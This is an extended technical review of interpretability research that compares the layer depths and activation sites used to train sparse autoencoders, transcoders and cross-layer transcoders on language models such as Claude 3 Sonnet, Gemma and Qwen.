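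Methods that decompose a model's weights instead of its activations might avoid this problem, because one component can include weights from several layers. Shi and colleagues describe one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which has recovered known mechanisms spread over several layers in toy networks. A successor that needs less compute restricts each component to a single weight matrix, so researchers would still have to work out which components in different layers belong together.

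## What measurements by depth say about the middle layers

Anthropic's third reason for its choice was that the middle layer probably contains abstract features. This claim is about depth and doesn't depend on whether layers compute features jointly, so researchers can check it by taking the same measurement at many layers of one model.

### What "abstract" means here

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic looked at neurons in models with 16 to 64 layers and described roughly how the layers divide the work. Early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases. One early neuron responded to the token "ing" where it completed "Trending", and three others responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Late layers turn words back into tokens. One late neuron responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model spell out "stragglers". Neurons in the middle layers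 often responded to ideas, including one that was active on numbers only when they were counts of people.

On this view, an abstract feature is one that depends little on surface form. A feature for car accidents should be active on any description of a car accident, in any wording or language, and inactive on a sentence that has the same words but a different meaning. Such features should become more common through the early layers and less common near the output.

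A feature can be interpretable without being abstract. A latent for the word "the" is easy to explain but not abstract, so interpretability scores for each layer would not show which layers have the most abstract features.

### The evidence in May 2024

Of the sources that Templeton and colleagues cite for the middle layer, the January 2024 note on an eight-layer model is the most relevant, because it used dictionaries. In it, Anthropic lists examples of latents from the MLPs of layers 2 to 7. Counting how many of the descriptions name a particular token or punctuation mark gives a crude measure of abstraction:

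| Layer | Latents listed | Limited to a particular token or mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

The early layers fit the expectation. A typical latent at layer 3 responds to "As" in violent or dramatic scenes, while one at layer 6 responds to descriptions of interpersonal conflict. Counting the latents that need a particular token is misleading at layer 7, because few do, but most still respond to the form of the text, such as LaTeX, Hebrew, Swedish or repeated letters.

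The examples are a poor sample, because the researchers were looking for latents relevant to safety. Layers 4 to 6, which they judged to have the most high-level features, are also a little past the middle. Since the model has eight layers and the list stops at 7, the numbering probably starts at 0, which would put all three layers in the second half. Even if it starts at 1, they run from half to three-quarters of the depth. Anthropic's evidence therefore supported choosing a layer somewhat past halfway at least as well as it supported choosing the halfway point.

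*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had reported a larger experiment a year earlier. It trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that use at most k neurons, on the MLPs of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment covered more than 100 features, including a document's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. With k = 1, a probe succeeds only if a single neuron tracks the feature well.

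Early layers represented many features with combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. The first quarter of the MLPs appeared to use much more superposition than the rest. Higher-level features of the context, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in middle layers.

This only partly supports the expectation. A probe with k = 1 would miss a feature spread over 30 neurons in an early layer, though a dictionary might find it. The experiment shows where contextual features line up with single neurons, which matters much less to someone training a dictionary.

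Sonnet's dictionaries later confirmed that the middle of the model contains abstract features. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the dictionaries were trained only on text. One responded both to code with security vulnerabilities and to discussions of them. But all three dictionaries came from the same layer, so they can't show whether a layer at 35 or 65 percent of the model's depth has more such features.

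### Deleting and swapping layers

Another way to study depth is to delete one layer of a model and measure how much perplexity rises. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

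Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them. This fits the earlier argument that neighbouring layers work almost in parallel, because the order of two blocks hardly matters if neither depends on the other's output. For the same reason, the exact layer on which a dictionary is trained probably matters little, so layers 15 and 17 of a 32-layer model should give similar features.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

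| Stage | What the layers do | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention is more local than later on, and the model fails without the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the model gets little closer to its prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | "Prediction neurons" appear |
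| Residual sharpening | Remove features that would add noise to the prediction | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

A prediction neuron's output strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens. In 11 models, these neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common at about 85 percent of the model's depth.

Lad and colleagues measured progress towards the final prediction with the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output matrix to the stream after each layer, as if the model stopped there. The resulting predictions hardly approached the final one during the second stage, then began to converge on it at about the depth where prediction neurons appeared.

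The best argument for training a dictionary halfway through a model is that the midpoint comes after most of the feature building and before most of the work of predicting the next token. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 autoencoder on a layer five-sixths of the way through, which would be close to where prediction neurons are most common if GPT-4 resembles the much smaller models measured.

The experiments measured predictions, so Lad and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that features become more abstract during the second stage. In one of those studies, probes for places and dates improved drastically over these layers. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and that averages over many tokens can hide patterns specific to certain kinds of token.

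### Which layer works best on practical tasks

A more direct way to compare layers is to use each one's vectors for tasks such as classifying texts or finding similar sentences. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports results for three models on MTEB, a standard collection of such tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

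Other layers easily outperform the last one, because it has to prepare the next token. The best layer was often near the middle, which is more useful for choosing where to train a dictionary, though later work has complicated this finding.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared layers across 25 models and 13 datasets and found that the best depth varied a good deal with the task and with how they summarised each text as a vector. In classification, 42.2 percent of runs peaked in the first third of the model, while tasks that compare two sentences more often peaked in the middle or later. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens, 61.1 percent of runs peaked early, but 66.8 percent peaked late when they used the vector of one special token that stands for the whole text.

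The early peaks may arise partly because many classification tasks need little abstraction. Words like "striker" and "penalty" are enough to identify an article about football, so a layer that still closely reflects the words can score very well. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a layer's features are abstract.

The choice of layer made a moderate difference. In 383 comparisons on encoders (models that read text in both directions), the last layer was best 23.5 percent of the time. The best layer beat the last layer by an average of 3 percentage points.

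These results may not apply to a model like Sonnet. All 25 models had fewer than 600 million parameters, and most were encoders. Batra and colleagues tested the four decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, only on multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the best layers were spread about evenly across the early, middle and late parts of the models.

### A dip in the middle

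Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested more directly how much surface form matters at each depth. Their models included Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, which are closer to Sonnet in design. Each test item has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that resembles the anchor in wording but differs in meaning. In an invented example, these could be:

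- "The nurse thanked the doctor" (anchor)
- "The doctor received the nurse's thanks" (paraphrase)
- "The doctor thanked the nurse" (distractor)

A layer passes if its vectors for the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's vector. With averaged token vectors, the pass rate often fell in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. If the middle layers depended least on surface form, they should have passed most often.

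On MTEB, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped in a similar way at roughly 40 to 60 percent of the depth. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the last one. Reranking scores stayed about constant with depth, and clustering scores generally improved.

The researchers also trained a linear probe at each layer to recover the input token from its vector. The probe did worst around the middle, as expected, but meaning was no easier to read there. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses surface form before it has fully organised the meaning. They therefore disagree with *Layer by Layer*, which associates the strongest representations with the highly compressed layers near the middle.

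This evidence counts only partly against dictionaries, because the distance between two vectors depends on everything they contain, and a few directions with large values can dominate it. If the squared distance between two sentences is 10 and an abstract feature contributes only 0.1, the feature would hardly affect the test, yet a dictionary could still give it a latent. However, the dip also appeared on tasks where a linear classifier could pick out the useful directions, which is a good reason not to assume that the exact midpoint is best.

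Translation would be a cleaner test of abstraction because it changes nearly every token while keeping the meaning. Lad and colleagues cite earlier research that divides translation inside a multilingual model into three phases: an input space, a concept space and an output space. Sonnet's multilingual latents fit that description, as do the latents for Hebrew and Swedish at layer 7 of the eight-layer model. But these observations come from different models and don't show how the share of multilingual latents changes with depth.

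### Dictionaries at several depths of one model

The most informative experiment would be to train dictionaries at many depths of one large model, with the same dictionary size, L0 and training data, and then measure what share of the latents at each depth respond to a paraphrase or translation but not to similarly worded text with a different meaning. Existing results are much more limited.

In Yun and colleagues' BERT dictionary, the direction for "left" became clear several layers before the one for measurements, which suggests that different features mature at different depths. Latents that are active on a large share of tokens follow the expected order more closely: they tend to represent structure in early layers, semantics in middle layers, and the upcoming output in the final layers.

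A dictionary trained on middle layers can still learn many surface features. Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on middle layers and found that latents relying on one or two layers tended to track patterns such as digits and punctuation. These were more common than latents that depended on several layers, which tended to detect concepts such as US states.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents at every layer of a small GPT-2 model, which had eight layers and 25 million parameters. They had trained the model itself on simple stories without typos. They aimed to detect unusual inputs, such as stories with typos, by looking for large reconstruction errors and activity in latents that rarely fire. The results were consistent across layers, so depth evidently mattered little for this purpose, though noticing a typo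 requires little abstraction.

### The depths that different groups chose

| Dictionary | Depth |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 50% |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B | about 60% (layer 19 of 32) |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | about 83% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 (wider sweeps) | 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% |

Goodfire trained its dictionary of 65,536 latents on the model's activations from chat conversations. Suresh and colleagues, who used it for their experiments on Llama, recommend choosing the layer by testing on held-out data and consider middle-to-late layers a reasonable choice in practice. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for every layer of its models, but offers a wider range of dictionary sizes and L0 values only at the four depths in the table.

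All of these are at the midpoint or later, except Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries at 25 percent. That fits the evidence fairly well. The first layers mainly assemble tokens, the last ones prepare the output, and studies disagree about which of the layers between them is best. For a single dictionary, any depth from about 50 to 70 percent would be reasonable.

If the best depth varies with the task and the model, it may be better to divide compute among several dictionaries than to use it all on one. With roughly the compute needed to train one dictionary on MLP neurons, a group could train dictionaries of the same size on the residual stream at all four of Gemma Scope 2's depths and compare them.

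### Depth is a separate choice from site

Anthropic could also have used the MLP halfway through Sonnet, so the evidence on depth doesn't favour the residual stream over an MLP. But depth probably matters more for an MLP than for the stream. A dictionary trained on a late MLP can find only what that layer computes, which may be mostly about the next token. The stream at the same depth still contains abstract features from earlier layers, unless something has erased them, so choosing a layer somewhat too late does less harm there.

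The stream also collects surface features from the early layers. Suppose 16 layers each add 1,000 features to the stream, nothing erases them, and the abstract share rises evenly from zero in the first layer to 60 percent in the sixteenth. The sixteenth layer then adds 600 abstract features, and the stream after it contains 4,800, or 30 percent of its 16,000 features. A large dictionary would find many more abstract features in the stream than in the MLP output, but a small one might use most of its latents on the stream's surface features and find more abstract features in the MLP output.

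## Experiments that compare sites within the same model

Comparing dictionaries trained on the residual stream and on an MLP in the same layer can test whether the residual stream is the better place to train one. Anthropic published no such comparison for Sonnet. Researchers at Google DeepMind published three in 2024, each while testing or releasing something else. The first came out in April, a month before the Sonnet paper.

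In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested gated autoencoders, in which one part of the encoder selects which latents are active and another sets how active they are. They trained gated and ordinary autoencoders on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output (before its final matrix) at four layers of Gemma-7B and five of Pythia-2.8B.

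### One set of dictionaries, two opposite rankings

The table shows gated dictionaries for three layers of Gemma-7B. All have 131,072 latents, and L0 is similar within each layer. The model's normal loss is 2.543.

| Layer | Site | L0 | Rise in loss with the dictionary | Rise in loss with the site set to zero | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Residual stream | 45.9 | 0.031 | 13.61 | 99.8% |
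| 6 | MLP output | 45.2 | 0.025 | 0.23 | 89.1% |
| 6 | Attention output | 38.7 | 0.021 | 0.19 | 88.7% |
| 13 | Residual stream | 31.8 | 0.106 | 27.82 | 99.6% |
| 13 | MLP output | 36.0 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 76.4% |
| 13 | Attention output | 28.1 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 63.8% |
| 20 | Residual stream | 29.3 | 0.235 | 17.05 | 98.6% |
| 20 | MLP output | 32.7 | 0.016 | 0.15 | 89.2% |
| 20 | Attention output | 22.8 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 88.2% |

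The residual stream dictionary ranks worst of the three at every layer when measured by the rise in loss and best when measured by the share of loss recovered, but neither ranking is good evidence about the dictionaries.

Comparing sites by the rise in loss puts the residual stream at a disadvantage, because later layers can't bypass an error there. Setting layer 13's attention output to zero raises the loss by only 0.014, because the stream still carries everything else to later layers. An attention dictionary that captured nothing would therefore score better on this measure than the stream dictionary, which raises the loss by 0.106.

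Loss recovered makes dictionaries trained on the residual stream look too good, because it compares them with setting the stream to zero, which damages the model severely. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.5. Setting the stream after layer 13 to zero produces a loss of 30.4. Presumably the remaining layers make confident wrong predictions because a zero vector is unlike anything they received in training. With the equal-probability loss as the baseline instead, the same dictionary recovers 98.9 percent of the loss, so the share it fails to recover nearly triples.

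At layer 27, the model's last, setting the MLP output to zero raised the loss by 23.6, more than zeroing the residual stream did, so a model can't always do without one MLP. At the same layer, some ordinary autoencoders on the attention output had an L0 of 0.0 and still "recovered" more than 120 percent of the loss. With no active latents, they could only output their learned offset, the same vector for every token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing this attention output with its average improved the model's predictions. They attributed this to a difference between their text and the data used to train Gemma.

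A fairer comparison would replace the same amount of computation at each site. The stream after layer 13 contains the outputs of 14 attention layers and 14 MLPs, so replacing each of them separately would take 28 dictionaries. If every pair raised the loss as much as the pair at layer 13, and the increases added up, the total increase would be 0.22, with about 900 latents active per token. The single stream dictionary raises the loss by half as much, with 32 active latents. This estimate is rough, because errors in one layer can grow or shrink in later ones, and the pair at layer 6 raises the loss about three times as much as the pair at layer 13. Still, the stream dictionary's higher loss seems to come from replacing far more of the model.

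Dead latents were a bigger problem on the residual stream, at least in Pythia-2.8B. So many latents died in early training runs there that Rajamanoharan and colleagues made most of their stream dictionaries a quarter of the size of the others. They also trained some full-size stream dictionaries at layer 16, including one with an L0 of 46 that had 38 percent of its latents alive, compared with 99 percent for an MLP output dictionary with an L0 of 51. Cunningham and colleagues had found that dead latents were the main obstacle on MLP neurons, so the site with the most dead latents seems to depend on the model and the training method.

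### Equal variance explained, unequal damage

Reconstruction error avoids the problem of bypassing because it doesn't involve the rest of the model. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents at the same three sites in layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Their paper, *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the thresholded design that Gemma Scope then used. In the Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues found that the share of unexplained variance was about the same at all three sites, while the rise in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream.

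Variance explained is measured relative to the size of the vector being reconstructed. Suppose the squared length of the residual stream averages 100, that of one MLP's output averages 2, and the dictionary at each site misses 20 percent. The stream dictionary then adds a squared error of 20 to the stream, and the MLP dictionary adds 0.4. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same score for variance explained even though one passes fifty times as much squared error to later layers.

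The share of variance a dictionary explains also depends on how evenly the variance is spread. In an invented example, two directions carry 80 percent of the residual stream's variance, while the MLP output's variance is spread evenly over all its directions. A stream dictionary that reproduces those two directions perfectly and a quarter of the remaining variance explains 85 percent of the total, while an MLP dictionary that reproduces 70 percent of the variance in every direction explains 70 percent. The stream dictionary scores higher even though it misses three-quarters of the variance outside those two directions, where most of the interesting features probably are.

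A few tokens with very long vectors can distort the score in the same way. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the tokens of the fixed prefix before each user's message have much longer vectors than other tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues left them out of training. They also excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text from their scores. Including such tokens could change the result of a comparison.

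How the sites compare also depends on the length of the text. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error rises quickly over the first few tokens at all three sites. The error for attention outputs then levels off at around 100 tokens, the error for the residual stream levels off more gradually, and the error for MLP outputs peaks at about the tenth token and then falls slightly. The MLP output would therefore compare less well with the other sites on single sentences than on long documents.

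### Interpretability ratings

Ratings of individual latents don't depend on how much of the model a dictionary replaces, so they should be easier to compare across sites. In the gated study, 12 raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, mostly without knowing the site. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found no sign of a difference between the three sites (p = 0.92), but with 114 latents per site, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

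The benefit of gating varied by site. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated latents scored 0.40 higher than ordinary ones on MLP outputs, but about the same on attention outputs (0.05 higher) and the residual stream (0.07 lower). A comparison that used only ordinary autoencoders might therefore have underrated the MLP output. Anthropic's dictionaries for Sonnet were ordinary autoencoders with an improved training recipe, so even a published site comparison from that time might not apply to later designs.

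*Jumping Ahead* used a language model, Gemini Flash, to write an explanation for each of 1,000 latents in 154 dictionaries. Gemini Flash then used each explanation to predict how active the latent was on each token. Its predictions were least accurate for attention outputs and for layer 20. Layer 20 is in the middle of the model's 42 layers, where Anthropic expected the most interesting features. The result is compatible with that expectation, because an abstract latent is probably harder to explain from a few examples than one for a particular word. The averages mix dictionaries with very different L0, and Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations.

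### Words with several meanings

The word "space" can mean the region beyond the Earth or a gap between someone's teeth. A good sparse autoencoder should use different latents for the two meanings and the same latent whenever the meaning is the same. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. The test checked whether the same latent was the most active one on the word in both sentences.

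Minegishi and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents each. The stream and MLP dictionaries had higher F1 scores than the attention dictionary. F1 combines how often pairs with the same meaning share a latent with how often pairs that share a latent have the same meaning. The attention dictionary had much higher specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings that get different latents. Minegishi and colleagues concluded that attention helps the model distinguish the meanings, which is plausible because attention brings information from the rest of the sentence to the word.

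But a useless dictionary can score well on either measure. As Minegishi and colleagues point out, one that picks latents at random has a specificity of nearly 100 percent, because it almost never picks the same latent twice. One that always picks the same latent for a given word, whatever its meaning, has an F1 score of 0.67. The best of three publicly available dictionaries they tested, also for GPT-2 Small, had an F1 score of only 0.73. The attention dictionary may therefore be sensitive to meaning or just inconsistent, and the other two may mostly have responded to the word itself.

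Minegishi and colleagues also used the same sparsity penalty at every site, which doesn't guarantee a similar L0. Their test gives no strong reason to prefer either the stream or the MLP output. It also covers only an early layer of a small model, where few layers have added to the stream.

### Transcoders against autoencoders

A transcoder spans two sites, an MLP's input and its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) argues that this makes it better than an autoencoder for explaining how one feature leads to another.

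Suppose researchers want to explain a latent in an autoencoder after an MLP, and an autoencoder before the MLP has a latent for Polish surnames. They can show that the surname latent helps activate the later latent on a particular text. But the effect passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so its size can change with the text. The researchers couldn't tell from this experiment whether Polish surnames always activate the later latent, or whether English surnames also do. Autoencoders on the residual stream have the same problem whenever there is an MLP between them.

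With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer, on the same token, is

fᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and wⱼ holds the encoder weights of latent j. Only fᵢ depends on the text, so researchers can compute the rest once from the weights and use it for every input. This helps them explain a computation, provided that the transcoder closely approximates the MLP. It matters less for surveying a model's features, which was Anthropic's main aim with Sonnet.

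Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether transcoder latents were harder to interpret. They looked at 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the same MLP's input, without knowing which was which.

| | Transcoder | Autoencoder on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
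| Interpretable, but tied to a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

The difference in the number of interpretable latents is too small to mean much, but the last row shows a clearer difference. An MLP's input comes from the residual stream, which still carries the token's identity, so an autoencoder trained on that input has to use latents to reconstruct that identity. A transcoder needs such latents only if the MLP uses that information.

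Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a much larger gap, but their autoencoders were trained on MLP outputs. They also tested a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map straight from the MLP's input to its output, so that the latents only have to account for the rest. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it for two tasks. One was to recognise texts that activate the latent ("detection"), and the other was to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were really the active ones ("fuzzing"). These are the results with 32 active latents per token:

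| Model | Site or method | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Autoencoder on MLP output | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | Autoencoder on MLP output | 78.4% | 72.7% | 0.49% |
| Pythia-410M | Skip transcoder | 89.5% | 83.8% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder on MLP output | 77.2% | 71.7% | 1.50% |
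| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder on MLP output | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

The loss figures are easier to compare than those for different sites, because the autoencoder and the transcoder both replace the output of the same MLP. The skip connection seems to cause the improvement in loss. On Pythia-160M, an ordinary transcoder was nearly as interpretable as the skip version but raised the loss by 1.23 percent, slightly more than the autoencoder did. Lieberum and colleagues likewise found that transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the loss more than MLP output dictionaries with the same L0. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from Gemma's newer type of MLP, the different training methods or a mistake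 in one of the implementations.

The skip connection also has a drawback that the interpretability scores don't capture, because they measure only the latents. Its linear map is a dense matrix that nobody has explained, and the more of the MLP's output it accounts for, the less the latents explain.

The two rating experiments together offer some indirect support for the residual stream. Interpretability ratings depend on when a latent is active, and therefore on what its encoder reads. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the MLP's input because a transcoder's encoder also reads that input, and the two were about equally interpretable. Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders that read the MLP's output, and the transcoders were much more interpretable. One explanation is that latents are easier to interpret when they read from the stream than when they read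 from what a single MLP adds to it. However, the experiments used different models and scoring methods, and the human ratings in the gated study showed no such difference between the stream and the MLP output.

Paulo and colleagues nonetheless recommend transcoders over residual-stream autoencoders for anyone training more than one dictionary on a model. They didn't test stream autoencoders themselves, and base this advice on the finding by Balagansky and colleagues that dictionaries on neighbouring layers of the stream learn very similar features, whereas those on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. Training a dictionary on every layer of the stream would therefore use much of the compute to learn duplicate features. That is a good reason not to train one on every layer, but the same overlap is a reason to choose the stream for someone who can train only one dictionary.

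### Where MLP neurons come in

Nearly all of these experiments used MLP outputs rather than the neurons that Anthropic studied in 2023. Much of the neurons' activity never reaches the MLP output, so comparing the stream with that output doesn't settle how the stream compares with the neurons.

The gated study did include neurons, but only in a one-layer model similar to Anthropic's, and without a residual stream dictionary to compare them with. *The Knowledge Microscope: Features as Better Analytical Lenses than Neurons* (2025) trained its dictionaries on MLP activations. It compares learned latents with single neurons, as Templeton and colleagues did for Sonnet, so it tests the method rather than the choice of site.

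The most direct comparison of MLP neurons with the residual stream is still the one in Anthropic's April 2024 notes, in which neither site was clearly better. That comparison used a four-layer model, which is too shallow to test whether the residual stream is a better site because it combines the outputs of many layers.

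## What has been trained and released since 2024

Experiments have not settled which site is best for training a dictionary. The sites that research groups have chosen since 2024 give some evidence of which of Anthropic's reasons have lasted. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because a group may choose a site out of habit, because its software already works there, or because it has the resources for only one.

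### Three public suites

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope for researchers outside industry, few of whom could afford to train a full set of dictionaries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) followed it with *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) comes from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Suite | Released | Models | Sites | Layers |
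|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output | All in 2B and 9B, some in 27B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | The same three, plus transcoders | All |
| Qwen-Scope | Spring 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | All |

All three suites leave out the MLP neurons, the site Anthropic used in 2023. The transcoders don't use them either, since they map an MLP's input to its output, both of which are as wide as the residual stream. This fits Anthropic's argument that training on a narrower site takes less compute.

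Gemma Scope 2 covers its three autoencoder sites equally at most dictionary sizes. It also has larger dictionaries at four selected depths, where only the residual stream has one with a million latents. Its developers presumably expected that many latents to be most useful there.

The suite also includes a crosscoder for every model, which covers the residual stream at the four selected depths. Each of its latents reads one of these layers and helps rebuild that layer and the later ones. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues gave cross-layer superposition as a reason for adding both the crosscoders and the skip connections in the transcoders. Anthropic had used the same problem in 2024 to argue for training on the residual stream.

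To save compute, McDougall and colleagues initialized each crosscoder from trained single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining the dictionaries produced latents at different layers for roughly the same concept, so they left out later latents that closely matched ones already chosen. The decoder directions stayed fairly close to their initial values during training. This is further evidence that features persist in the stream, although training that starts from a good solution often ends near it anyway.

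Google recommends residual-stream dictionaries for steering or finding features linked to a behaviour, and transcoders at every layer for tracing circuits. In the model card *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, it recommends the dictionaries from the four selected depths to anyone not doing full circuit analysis.

### Why Qwen-Scope covers only the stream

Qwen-Scope has 544 dictionaries in 14 groups, and each group covers every layer of one model. Each dictionary has 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. In describing the training, the Qwen team gives no reason for using only the residual stream, but the applications suggest one.

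In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the latents by how active they were on the response, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed its direction in the residual stream, after which the answer stayed in English. They also used latents to compare benchmarks, classify toxic text and guide further training. These uses depend on knowing which features are present, but not which component computed them.

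The compute needed for training may also have mattered. Two of the seven models are mixtures of experts, and one of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, the same as Qwen3-1.7B. A dictionary of 32,768 latents therefore has about 134 million weights on either model. Training it takes no more compute for the larger model, apart from the compute used to run the language model itself.

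He et al. trained dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3 and consider their coverage of attention and MLP outputs an advantage over Qwen-Scope.

### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Anthropic went partly back to the MLP in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain how a model arrives at its answer to a particular prompt. They considered sparse autoencoders "suboptimal" for this because the autoencoders "decompose representations rather than computations". Instead, they trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

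A cross-layer transcoder has a set of latents for each layer of the model, and it works in four steps:

1. The latents at layer l read the residual stream at that layer, x(l). Their activations are f(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l)), where E(l) is the encoder matrix and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.
2. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. In a model with 18 MLPs, a latent at the fifth has 14 directions.
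3. The predicted MLP output at layer l adds up what the latents at that layer and all earlier layers write to it: m̂(l) = D(1→l) f(1) + D(2→l) f(2) + … + D(l→l) f(l).
4. Training reduces the squared difference between m̂(l) and the real MLP output m(l), summed over all layers, plus a penalty on activity.

The researchers then replace the MLPs with these predictions. For a given prompt, they add back the remaining error at each layer, so that the output exactly matches the original model's, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The input to any latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the errors.

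Suppose a latent at layer 3 has an activation of 2.0 and writes to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5, using one direction for each layer. A latent at layer 6 reads the sum of these outputs from the residual stream, and the dot products of its encoder weights with the three directions are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Ignoring attention, the direct link between the two latents has a strength of 2.0 × (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.9.

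Dunefsky and colleagues had already used ordinary transcoders, one per MLP, to get direct links of this kind, which autoencoders on the residual stream can't provide. Ameisen and colleagues call the network of links for one prompt an attribution graph. They remove its less influential parts and check the rest by changing latents in the original model.

### Chains that collapse into one latent

Transcoders in general provide direct links, and letting them write to several layers also shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with latents at layer 1.

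Ameisen and colleagues report the path length for one sample prompt and the two scores for another. Both methods had 10 million latents in total.

| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather than to reconstruction errors. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important part of the graph comes from something other than an error.

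The two methods differ greatly in replacement score but hardly at all in completeness, which may be due to their different path lengths. Preserving 78 percent of the influence at each step leaves 40 percent after 3.7 steps, while preserving 80 percent leaves 60 percent after 2.3 steps. These results are close to the actual replacement scores, but the path lengths come from a different prompt, so some of the agreement may be coincidence. Most of the gain could therefore come from losing information at fewer steps, with little improvement in the individual latents.

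Shorter paths can also hide things the model does. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and then the two kinds of latent strengthening each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this. If the model works that way, the cross-layer transcoder gets the right output through different steps than the model uses.

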